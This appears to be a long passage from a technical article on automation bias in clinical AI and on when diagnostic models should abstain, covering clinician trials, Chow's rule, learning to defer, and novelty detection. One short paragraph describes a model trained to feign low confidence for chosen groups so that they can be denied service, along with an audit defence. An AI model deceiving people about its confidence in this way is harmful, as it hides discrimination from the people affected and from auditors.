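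Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger trial with hospital clinicians in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe adequately. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while those from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3.

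Training physicians to use AI does not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course, part of it on how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult the recommendations.

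AI advice can still help on average when mistakes are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 2.3% of 5,264 assisted readings, and pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1%. This average benefit offers little protection to a patient whose disease was missing from the training data, because the model's mistakes are not rare for such patients.

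### When the model marks nothing

A model can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed the cancer in 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. They also scanned these images slightly less actively when using the tool, making 0.44 eye fixations per second instead of 0.47.

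The study had only ten readers, and all of them did the unaided reading first. But any memory of the images should have helped them the second time, so the order probably doesn't explain the 32-point drop. The readers apparently took an unmarked area to mean that nothing was there. The liver models' blank outputs could have the same effect on a radiologist. Software that abstains by leaving the screen blank is therefore likely to give false reassurance. It needs to display a message that it has not assessed the case.

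### How far experience protects

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but the results differ on how much. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced mammography readers did better than the beginners but still got more than half of the cases wrong. In the skin experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy in every experience group.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has the most encouraging result. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries, on scans that included false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. The result for very experienced readers comes from only a handful of people and 30 readings per condition, the same number as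 in each of the other groups.

Confidence in their own diagnosis partly protects experts from wrong advice. When the skin model disagreed with an expert, the expert switched 29.8% of the time if confident and 53.9% if not. The least experienced raters tended to accept contradictory advice even when confident. Experience is therefore likely to help least with diseases the doctor has seldom seen, which may well include those rare enough to be missing from the training data.

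*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

### Confidence, citations and explanations

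The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch suggested three remedies: displaying the probability the model assigns to each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making users feel accountable for their own decisions.

The raters in the skin experiment changed their minds more often when the model displayed a much higher probability for its top diagnosis than for theirs. That is sensible if the model is less confident when it is wrong. But the melanoma detector that was about as confident on keratoses as on real melanomas would have pushed them towards the wrong answer on the keratoses.

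A confidence signal from outside the model may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical confidence rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

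The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The errors were also inserted on purpose, and other models may detect these more easily than errors caused by a gap in knowledge that all the models share. For example, three models that have never encountered a new disease could all give a wrong diagnosis a green light.

Explanations have a mixed record. In the *JAMA* trial, they did not reduce the harm from biased predictions, even though they visibly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding heatmaps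 raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement.

Two smaller or narrower studies were more favourable. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* reported automation bias in 36.1% of cases where the AI's output was designed to contradict the evidence, and in about 17% when heatmaps accompanied the output, but only six radiologists took part. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different kinds of written explanation with physicians and concluded that seeing the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped them correct the model's errors. However, the literature summary in *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

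A language model's answer with citations can help physicians or mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's answer with its sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the answer. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

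Citations were a useful guide on average, since the model was right on 92.9% of questions with a supporting source and 65.8% of those without. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34.0% if they did not. But when the model was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the model's answer, compared with 23 of 25 where they did not. These groups were small and based on the physicians' own ratings, so the study doesn't prove that the citations caused physicians to change their answers.

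### Showing the deferral, the guess or both

Most evaluations of abstention combine separate records of what the model and the doctor said, and assume that a doctor who receives a referred case will perform as well as one working alone. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption outside medicine. In the study, 198 people recruited online decided whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model had abstained on every photograph because its score fell in a range where it was less reliable than a person. The researchers balanced the set so that the model's guesses were right half the time.

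Each participant saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with only the model's guess and some with both. Participants' accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the deferral note alone. The published averages imply about 59% with both and 56% with the guess alone. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because the note led them to expect a difficult image.

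The guess did harm because people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. On images the model got right, most people would have agreed with it anyway, so seeing the guess raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. On images it got wrong, people were unsure, and seeing the guess lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. A hospital that shows a doctor the suppressed diagnosis "for information" could therefore lose much of the benefit of abstaining.

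Bondi and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. They also gave the test to two wildlife experts. The deferral note helped both, but the note and the guess together had slightly different effects.

### Abstention on part of a diagnosis

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test in medicine. In it, 259 clinicians in nine US states decided whether to give patients with acute respiratory failure antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD. Each clinician handled three cases alone and six with a model that scored the three conditions separately. One randomly chosen group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the model's wrong scores, and still saw the rest.

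The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld every wrong score and some correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld scores were correct. No real detector is nearly this accurate, so the experiment measures how people respond to almost ideal abstention. The table covers only the conditions for which the model's score was wrong or withheld.

| | Clinician alone | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
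|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. Clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments when the model abstained than when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues consider missed treatments more worrying, because leaving acute respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than giving an unnecessary drug. Clinicians' overall accuracy was not significantly lower than when they worked alone, but the estimates are imprecise, and the increase in missed treatments was significant.

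Clinicians may have read "defers" as "probably not". They undertreated even though they had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Showing scores for only some conditions may also have drawn their attention to those conditions. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia, a clinician can easily treat the heart failure and forget the antibiotics. Bondi and colleagues' participants had only one question to answer, which may be why a deferral helped them.

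The missed-treatment rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. Practice with such tools may therefore help, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners benefited more from abstention than physicians did. Their accuracy was 66% alone, 48% with wrong scores and 61% with deferrals, compared with 62%, 52% and 54% for physicians.

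### Trusting the answers and ignoring the referrals

Abstention might make people trust the remaining answers too much. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and an abstention rule refers 200 cases, including 80 of the 100 errors. The error rate falls from 10% across all cases to 2.5% among the 800 that the model still answers. A doctor who sees one mistake in 40 answers has good reason to be less vigilant, but the abstention score failed to detect the 20 mistakes that remain.

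Abstention could still be worthwhile. A careful doctor who caught 70% of the original 100 errors would let 30 through, while one who never checked the answered cases would let through all 20 errors among them. The second doctor would also make some mistakes on the 200 referred cases, which could easily erase that advantage. Neither deferral experiment shows how much trust grows, since Bondi and colleagues used only photographs on which the model had deferred, and Jabbour and colleagues' main results concern the withheld scores.

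Frequent referrals carry the opposite risk, alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because most of them are false. The evidence is indirect. Besides probabilities, Tschandl and colleagues offered their raters a search tool that showed similar images with known diagnoses. It took 16.5 seconds per case, compared with 4.6 for the probabilities, and raters used it less and less. In the eye-tracking study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Readers also rightly dismissed many of the false marks, but people who get into that habit may dismiss a correct mark as well.

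Ignoring an abstention is less dangerous than ignoring a warning beside a wrong answer, because the doctor has no wrong answer to follow. The main risk is that doctors stop giving extra attention to the cases the model abstains on. If nine in ten of these turn out to be ordinary cases that the model could have handled, the tenth is unlikely to get the extra care it needs.

### Whether human review is already enough

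A sceptic could argue that models need not abstain, because a clinician reviews their output anyway. The review *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* calls continuous physician supervision essential for keeping language models' errors from spreading, and many would also call it sufficient. Clinicians can examine the patient, they know the history, and they may recognise a disease missing from the training data.

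Some evidence supports this confidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics in which the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's assessment were almost impossible to distinguish from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's assessment wholesale, but it does not show how they would have responded to a confident wrong answer.

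In the experiments with wrong answers, review worked only part of the time. Chanda and colleagues' physicians kept their correct diagnosis in 31 of the 48 cases where the model wrongly contradicted it, and gave it up in the other 17. Review is less effective when the clinician would have been wrong without the model. Without seeing the model's guess, Bondi and colleagues' participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Human reviewers may therefore be least reliable on the cases where the model needs correcting.

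Leveson advises that a monitor should be independent of the device it monitors, but clinicians who have already seen the model's answer are no longer fully independent of it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, accepts that automation bias can impair readers' oversight. Trials summarised in *AI Consilium* found that physicians working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone, which would be surprising if they reliably caught its mistakes and kept its correct answers.

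Malpractice law may discourage clinicians from overruling a model. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who correctly doubts a model's confident diagnosis of nevus would then have a personal reason to accept it. If the model abstains, the doctor has no machine diagnosis to overrule.

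Human review is worth having, but these results do not support relying on it alone. They also do not support treating abstention as a complete substitute for better models, because clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were correct only five percentage points more often with almost ideal abstention than with wrong advice. A hospital that introduces abstention should therefore measure how its clinicians handle referred cases, especially how many needed treatments they miss.

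## When abstaining costs less than answering

A referral takes a clinician's time and can delay treatment, so a model that refers too many cases may do more harm than one that sometimes guesses. Engineers faced this trade-off long before medical AI, in machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when such a machine should leave a smudged character unidentified, and returned to the problem in 1970. The result, known as Chow's rule, is still the usual starting point for deciding when a model should abstain.

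### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If class k has a probability of pₖ, then answering k is wrong with probability 1 − pₖ, so its expected cost is also 1 − pₖ. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, with an expected cost of 1 − p_max. Abstaining is cheaper still when

1 − p_max > c, which means p_max < 1 − c

If an error has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of c = 0.2, the model should abstain whenever its highest probability is below 0.8. The scoring rule that Terven and colleagues used for language models sets the same threshold, with τ = 1 − c. With two classes, the highest probability is never below 0.5, so abstaining never lowers the expected penalty if c is at least 0.5.

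The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether a class has probability 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. A somewhat miscalibrated model can therefore still make every abstention decision correctly, as long as its errors never move a probability across the threshold.

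### Coverage and selective risk

A model that can abstain has two parts, a classifier f and a selection function g. For an input x, the model gives the answer f(x) if g(x) = 1 and abstains if g(x) = 0. Usually g just compares a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

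Here E is the average over all cases, y is the true label and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among answered cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured several points on such a curve for a network trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10. For each point, they chose a maximum error rate and searched for a confidence threshold that would keep the network's error rate below it with 99.9% probability. They then tested the threshold on photographs they had set aside.

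| Maximum error rate chosen | Error rate among answered photographs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 6.5% | 100% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 90% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |

The network could cut its errors to less than a sixth of their original number by declining about a fifth of the photographs. This reduction is guaranteed only for new photographs from the same source as those used to set the threshold for declining, so the guarantee would not cover an unfamiliar input.

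Eliminating errors can require a great many abstentions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a learner that starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is always right. It answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it abstains, is given the correct answer and removes the rules that were wrong. With 1,000 rules, it never makes a mistake but may abstain 999 times. A variant that may make one mistake needs at most 63 abstentions. No medical model starts with a list that is sure to contain a perfect rule, but the example shows how much allowing even one error can reduce abstention.

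#### Setting a cost, an error limit or a referral limit

Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for abstaining, which may be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to a driver who may be asleep. A hospital could instead fix the highest error rate it will accept and maximise coverage, the share of cases the model answers, or fix the coverage and minimise errors. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a limit on abstentions when the bottleneck is how fast people can process the referred cases.

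In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the best strategy under each of these approaches is to compute the expected loss of answering each case, answer if the loss is below a cut-off, and refer the case if it is above. The strategies differ only in the cut-off and in how they handle cases exactly at the cut-off, which may need a random choice.

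#### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

Abstaining on low-confidence cases works only if the confidence score ranks cases in roughly the right order. Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among the answered cases if and only if no confidence band has higher accuracy than the cases above it.

Unfamiliar inputs can easily violate this condition. Suppose the melanoma-or-nevus model gives 300 familiar lesions a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9 and gets 255 right. It gives another 140 familiar lesions and 60 keratoses a confidence above 0.9, and gets 138 of the familiar lesions right and all the keratoses wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, it gets 393 of 500 answers right, or 79%. If a hospital raises the threshold to 0.9 to be more careful, the model gets 138 of 200 answers right, or 69%.

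Recalibration would not necessarily help, because it can lower every confidence figure and still leave the keratoses ranked highest. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows more generally that calibration alone cannot correct a wrong ranking. Doku's experiments suggest when abstaining may fail to improve accuracy. In hospital triage data, where the uncertainty came mainly from missing observations, accuracy rose almost steadily with the threshold. In film ratings that had drifted over time, abstaining based on the number of past ratings led to as many drops in accuracy as abstaining at random.

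### When a missed cancer costs more than a needless treatment

Chow's simple rule treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose a hospital assigns the following illustrative penalties to each outcome for a skin lesion.

| Model's output | Patient has cancer | Patient does not have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign" | 100 | 0 |
| "Cancer" | 0 | 5 |
| Refer for human review | 2 | 2 |

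If the probability of cancer is p, answering "benign" has an expected cost of 100p, answering "cancer" has an expected cost of 5(1 − p), and review costs 2. Review costs less than answering "benign" when p is above 0.02, and less than answering "cancer" when p is below 0.6. The model should therefore refer every lesion with a probability of cancer between 0.02 and 0.6.

No single confidence threshold would produce this result. For a lesion with p = 0.03, the model would answer "benign" with 97% confidence, but it should refer the lesion because that answer has an expected cost of 3. For a lesion with p = 0.65, the model should answer "cancer" with only 65% confidence, because immediate treatment has an expected cost of 1.75.

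The cost of review also determines whether abstaining is ever worthwhile. The two answers have the same expected cost, 4.76, when p is 5/105, or about 0.048. At any other probability, the better answer costs less than that, so abstaining is never worthwhile if review costs more than 4.76. If review costs 4, abstaining is worthwhile only when p is between 0.04 and 0.2.

### What happens when the probability is wrong

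Now suppose a patient has an unfamiliar kind of lesion with a true cancer risk of 0.3, but the model gives it a probability of 0.005. Using the model's probability, the expected cost is 0.5 for answering "benign" and 2 for review, so the model answers "benign". The calculation is correct but the probability is wrong, so the patient is sent home without review even though the real expected cost of that answer is 30.

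Changing the costs is a poor remedy. The rule would refer this lesion only if review cost less than 0.5. The model would then also refer every familiar lesion with a probability of cancer between 0.005 and 0.9, which could mean referring most of the clinic's patients.

According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class to compensate for errors in the estimates. This can help if a model consistently overstates the probability of one diagnosis, but there is no reason to expect thresholds tuned on melanomas and moles to suit a disease that is neither.

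#### Why even a perfect classifier needs a second test

A better classifier would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a lesion has a 0.9 probability of being a keratosis, 0.099 of being a nevus and 0.001 of being a melanoma. A perfect classifier for only nevus and melanoma would divide 0.099 by 0.1 and report "nevus, 99%". That figure is correct for a choice between those two diseases, even though the lesion is probably a keratosis. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that, for some class probabilities, no confidence threshold gives the same decisions as the best abstention rule.

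They also derived that best rule. For an input x that could occur among familiar cases, a model should abstain when

(1 − a − b)(1 − p_max) + b · P_out(x) / P_in(x) > a

Here p_max is the highest probability among the known classes. P_in(x) and P_out(x) describe how common inputs like x are among familiar and unfamiliar cases, respectively. The constant a reflects the penalty for refusing a familiar case, and b the penalty for answering an unfamiliar one. The first term measures doubt about the diagnosis, as in Chow's rule, and the second measures novelty. The model should always abstain on an input that could never occur among familiar cases.

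If a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a lesion image has a top probability of 0.99, the left side is 0.007 + 0.02 = 0.027 when such an image is a tenth as common among unfamiliar cases as among familiar ones. This is below 0.1, so the model should answer. If the image is equally common in both groups, the left side is 0.207 and the model should abstain, although its confidence has not changed. When b is zero, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule of the same form by assigning costs to each kind of mistake.

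P_out is hard to specify because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar cases will look like. Developers have to estimate the ratio, use another novelty score instead, or collect examples of unfamiliar inputs. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) recommends a simpler safeguard, having a person handle any case with a rare combination of features, however confident the model is.

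The novelty test can also be a separate filter that screens cases before they reach the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a hospital could add such a filter to an existing model and would know why the filter had rejected a case. But a separate filter can't learn from the classifier's mistakes, so it usually detects only novelty, and ambiguous cases need another rule.

### The argument for "I don't know"

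Before a developer can choose a threshold, the model has to be able to abstain. Kompa and colleagues argued in 2021 that medical models should have this ability and that most published work neglected it. They found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining when uncertain. The four detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, skin cancer in photographs, and pneumonia and tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Four papers are a small sample, and a product built on one of them could add the mechanism later, but other researchers were likely to copy these models.

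Their argument starts from medical practice, where a physician who sees an unusual case asks a colleague. A model that always answers gives users no signal to consult anyone. Balsubramani makes a similar comparison with a family doctor, who can either risk a bad mistake or make a referral that will almost certainly take time and money. Schuster (2024) adds in *Abstaining Machine Learning* that people expect human experts to admit when they don't know, and trust them partly because they do.

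Abstention also gives doctors a chance to get better information. Kompa and colleagues suggest that when a model is unsure whether a patient has sepsis, doctors could order more laboratory tests and run the model again. They also describe a model that locates organs in MRI scans and is given a scan of a patient with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs are mirrored. They say the model would be highly uncertain. It should be, but many of the models tested on unfamiliar inputs still made confident predictions.

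Kompa and colleagues would still let clinicians see the model's output when the model abstains. But in the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, showing the model's guess removed most of the benefit of the deferral message. A safer design would probably hide the guess until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis.

### Scarce reviewers and delay

The most practical objection is that hospitals don't have enough specialists to take the referred cases. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022), the best method for detecting fluid around the lungs was 96% accurate on the X-rays it classified but deferred 36% of patients. To bring the error rate down to about 1%, it had to defer 70%. A radiology department that had hired fewer people because it expected automation could not handle that many referrals.

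Where a clinician already reviews every output, abstention adds no cases and only changes which ones get the most attention. Where the model works alone, the department can set coverage to match its staff and accept more errors. It should then choose referrals by expected saving rather than by uncertainty. With the skin costs above, reviewing a lesion with p = 0.5 saves only 0.5, because immediate treatment would cost 2.5 and review costs 2. Reviewing a lesion with p = 0.05 saves 2.75. If reviewers have time for only one of these lesions, they should take the second, even though the model gives it a 95% probability of being benign.

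Delay is a more serious objection, because it does the most harm to the sickest patients. Suppose waiting for review adds 10 to the cost if the lesion is cancer. The expected cost of review becomes 2 + 10p, and the range of p in which review has the lowest expected cost shrinks from 0.02–0.6 to about 0.022–0.2. Above 0.2, immediate treatment now has a lower expected cost than review.

A model's abstention threshold should account for the harm that delay can cause, so it should differ between diseases. A patient with a mole can usually wait a week for a review, but one with a collapsed lung may not be able to wait an hour. A hospital can also reduce the harm by starting a low-risk treatment or moving the patient to the front of the queue while the review is pending.

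### Learning to defer

Another objection is that the clinician may do worse than the model on the cases the model refers. A blurred photograph, for example, is hard for anyone to interpret. Chow's rule does not account for this, because it assigns every referral the same cost c, whoever receives the case.

Learning to defer replaces that fixed cost with the clinician's expected error plus the cost of the clinician's time. The model should defer when its own expected error is greater than this sum. Suppose the clinician's time costs 0.02, on a scale where an error costs 1. On a blurred photograph, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the dermatologist 30%, so the model should answer. On a clear photograph of an unusual lesion, the model has an 8% chance of being wrong and the dermatologist 1%, so it should defer. Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would make the wrong decision in both cases,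 abstaining on the blurred photograph and answering on the clear one.

According to Doku's review, Madras and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018 to make people and models more accurate and fairer together. Mozannar and Sontag strengthened its theoretical basis in 2020. To use it, developers need an estimate of the clinician's error on each case. Liu and colleagues describe two sources for this estimate: the clinician's record on similar patients and a second network that predicts when experts will disagree.

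The paper's method begins with 50 networks that differ only in their random starting points. A smaller network receives the 50 probabilities and two measures of their uncertainty, and returns either a diagnosis or "defer". In the test on fluid around the lungs, an earlier learning-to-defer method, which lacked the uncertainty measures, had to defer 69% of patients to match the accuracy the new method reached by deferring 36%. A simple rule that deferred patients when the 50 networks disagreed could not work on the X-rays, because all 50 agreed on every patient, including those they misdiagnosed.

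Liu and colleagues had no records of several experts diagnosing the same patients, so they gave every deferral the same penalty. When they scored the whole system, they also assumed that every deferred patient received the correct diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find cases the model is likely to get wrong, but not whether a doctor would do better on them.

To make the comparison properly, a hospital should measure how clinicians perform on cases the model has deferred to them. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians missed more needed treatments after a deferral than when they worked alone, so using their unaided record would have made deferral look better than it was.

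Learning to defer has the same weakness as Chow's rule on unfamiliar inputs. It estimates the model's error from past cases, and if those cases included no keratoses, the estimate for a keratosis may be far too low. The dermatologist would then never receive the case, even though they might recognise the growth at once. Like Chow's rule, learning to defer needs a separate test for novelty.

### Unequal referrals between patient groups

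Abstention can affect some groups of patients more than others. Suppose a skin model trained mostly on photographs of light skin refers 10% of 900 patients with light skin and 40% of 100 patients with dark skin. Patients with dark skin are four times as likely to wait for a specialist, even though the overall referral rate of 13% sounds reasonable.

Making the model answer more often for those patients would equalise the referral rates, but it would also produce more wrong diagnoses in the group least represented in its training data. If the referrals reflect real gaps in that data, they are better than confident errors. They still burden patients who did nothing to cause the gaps, so the developer should collect more photographs of dark skin, and the hospital should make sure referred patients are seen quickly.

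A hospital has to report coverage and selective risk separately for each group to notice the problem. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest limiting the risk of harm in a protected group to, for example, 5/4 of the risk in other groups. For a model that abstains, the calculation should include harm from both waiting and wrong answers. Otherwise a model could meet the limit by abstaining on most patients in the protected group.

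Abstention can also hide deliberate discrimination. Rabanser shows that an organisation could train a model to report low confidence for chosen people while its accuracy remains high, and then deny them a service, citing caution. The proposed defence checks the model's calibration and uses cryptography to verify its outputs. If a model reports 60% confidence for a group but is right 95% of the time, the reported confidence does not reflect its actual accuracy. An auditor needs enough labelled cases from the affected group to detect this.

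### When abstaining is not fail-safe

Abstention is fail-safe only if someone who is likely to do better than the model can take over the case before waiting does serious harm. That person also has to know that the model has made no assessment, which a blank screen does not make clear.

An emergency department at night may have nobody available for human review, the option that cost 2 in the skin example. If the model abstains and the patient goes untreated, the result is the same as if it had answered "benign". Suppose the patient has a 0.3 probability of a dangerous condition and errors cost the same as in that example. Leaving the patient untreated then costs 30 on average, while treatment costs 3.5. If the case is familiar, the model should give its best answer and state how uncertain it is.

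An unfamiliar case is harder because the model's probability of 0.3 may be wrong. The hospital then needs a default, chosen in advance, that does not depend on that probability. Here the default would be to treat, since a needless treatment costs 5 and a missed case costs 100. This default resembles the railway semaphore more than a blank output does.

Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that when a machine acts within milliseconds, people have no time to review its decisions, and the only fallback is an automatic stop, like the dead man's handle on a train. But a surgical robot that stops in the middle of a cut may still leave the patient in danger.

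Sometimes no default treatment decision is safe. A drug that dissolves blood clots can save a patient with one kind of stroke and kill a patient with another, so giving it and withholding it can both be disastrous. If a model can't reliably classify the stroke on a scan, abstaining protects the patient only if the hospital has arranged for a specialist to read the scan in time, on site or remotely. A hospital that can't arrange this should not count the model's ability to abstain as a safeguard.

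## How a model can be made to recognise unfamiliar inputs and abstain

A rule for abstaining works only if the score it relies on differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Developers can compute that score from the network's output, from disagreement between several networks, or from the distance between a new case and the training cases. They can also train the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Each of these methods misses some kinds of unfamiliar input, so some recent systems combine several.

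### Scores from the output layer

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability. It works with any trained classifier and takes almost no extra computing time, so researchers use it as the baseline for other methods. It fails when the network is confident about an unfamiliar input, as Young and colleagues' melanoma detector was about keratoses.

Temperature scaling lowers every confidence if its constant, called the temperature, is above 1. In a two-class model this can't improve detection, because the confidences stay in the same order. With three or more classes, the order can change. Suppose one image has logits of 5, 3 and −5, and another has 5, 2 and 2. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91, so a rising threshold would reject the first image before the second. At a temperature of 10, they are 0.46 and 0.40, so the threshold would reject the second image first.

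The new order is an improvement only if the second image is the unfamiliar one. Developers therefore tune the temperature on a validation set that contains unfamiliar examples (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021, *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*). A temperature that works for those examples may not work for other unfamiliar diseases.

### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar cases, but nothing makes them agree on unfamiliar ones. If five networks give an unfamiliar lesion melanoma probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, the average is 0.55. A model that uses this average would abstain under most confidence thresholds, although three of the five networks gave their own answers a probability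 of at least 0.90.

Five networks that all output 0.55 also average 0.55, but their agreement suggests that the lesion is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.35 in the first, where the networks disagree, and zero in the second.

Dropout sampling gets a similar effect from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. For dropout sampling, the developer leaves it on afterwards and runs each image through the network several times. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, tested a version that applied dropout at a rate of 10% after each of two added layers. They ran each piece of an image through the network five times and used the standard deviation of the results as the measure of uncertainty. The repeated runs made this version five times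 slower than the method they preferred.

Both methods fail when the networks, or the repeated runs, agree on a wrong answer, as Liu and colleagues' 50 networks did on chest X-rays. To find ways to make ensembles more varied, Roy and colleagues measured how often pairs of skin models gave different top diagnoses. Models disagreed least when they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training cases, and most when they were pretrained on different kinds of images. Combining models with different pretraining helps, but if none of them was trained on keratoses, they may still all classify one as a melanoma.

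### Distance from the training cases

The output layer discards much of what a network computes about an image. Distance methods use the features just before that layer instead. The best known fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the training features of each class and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new case from the class average:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

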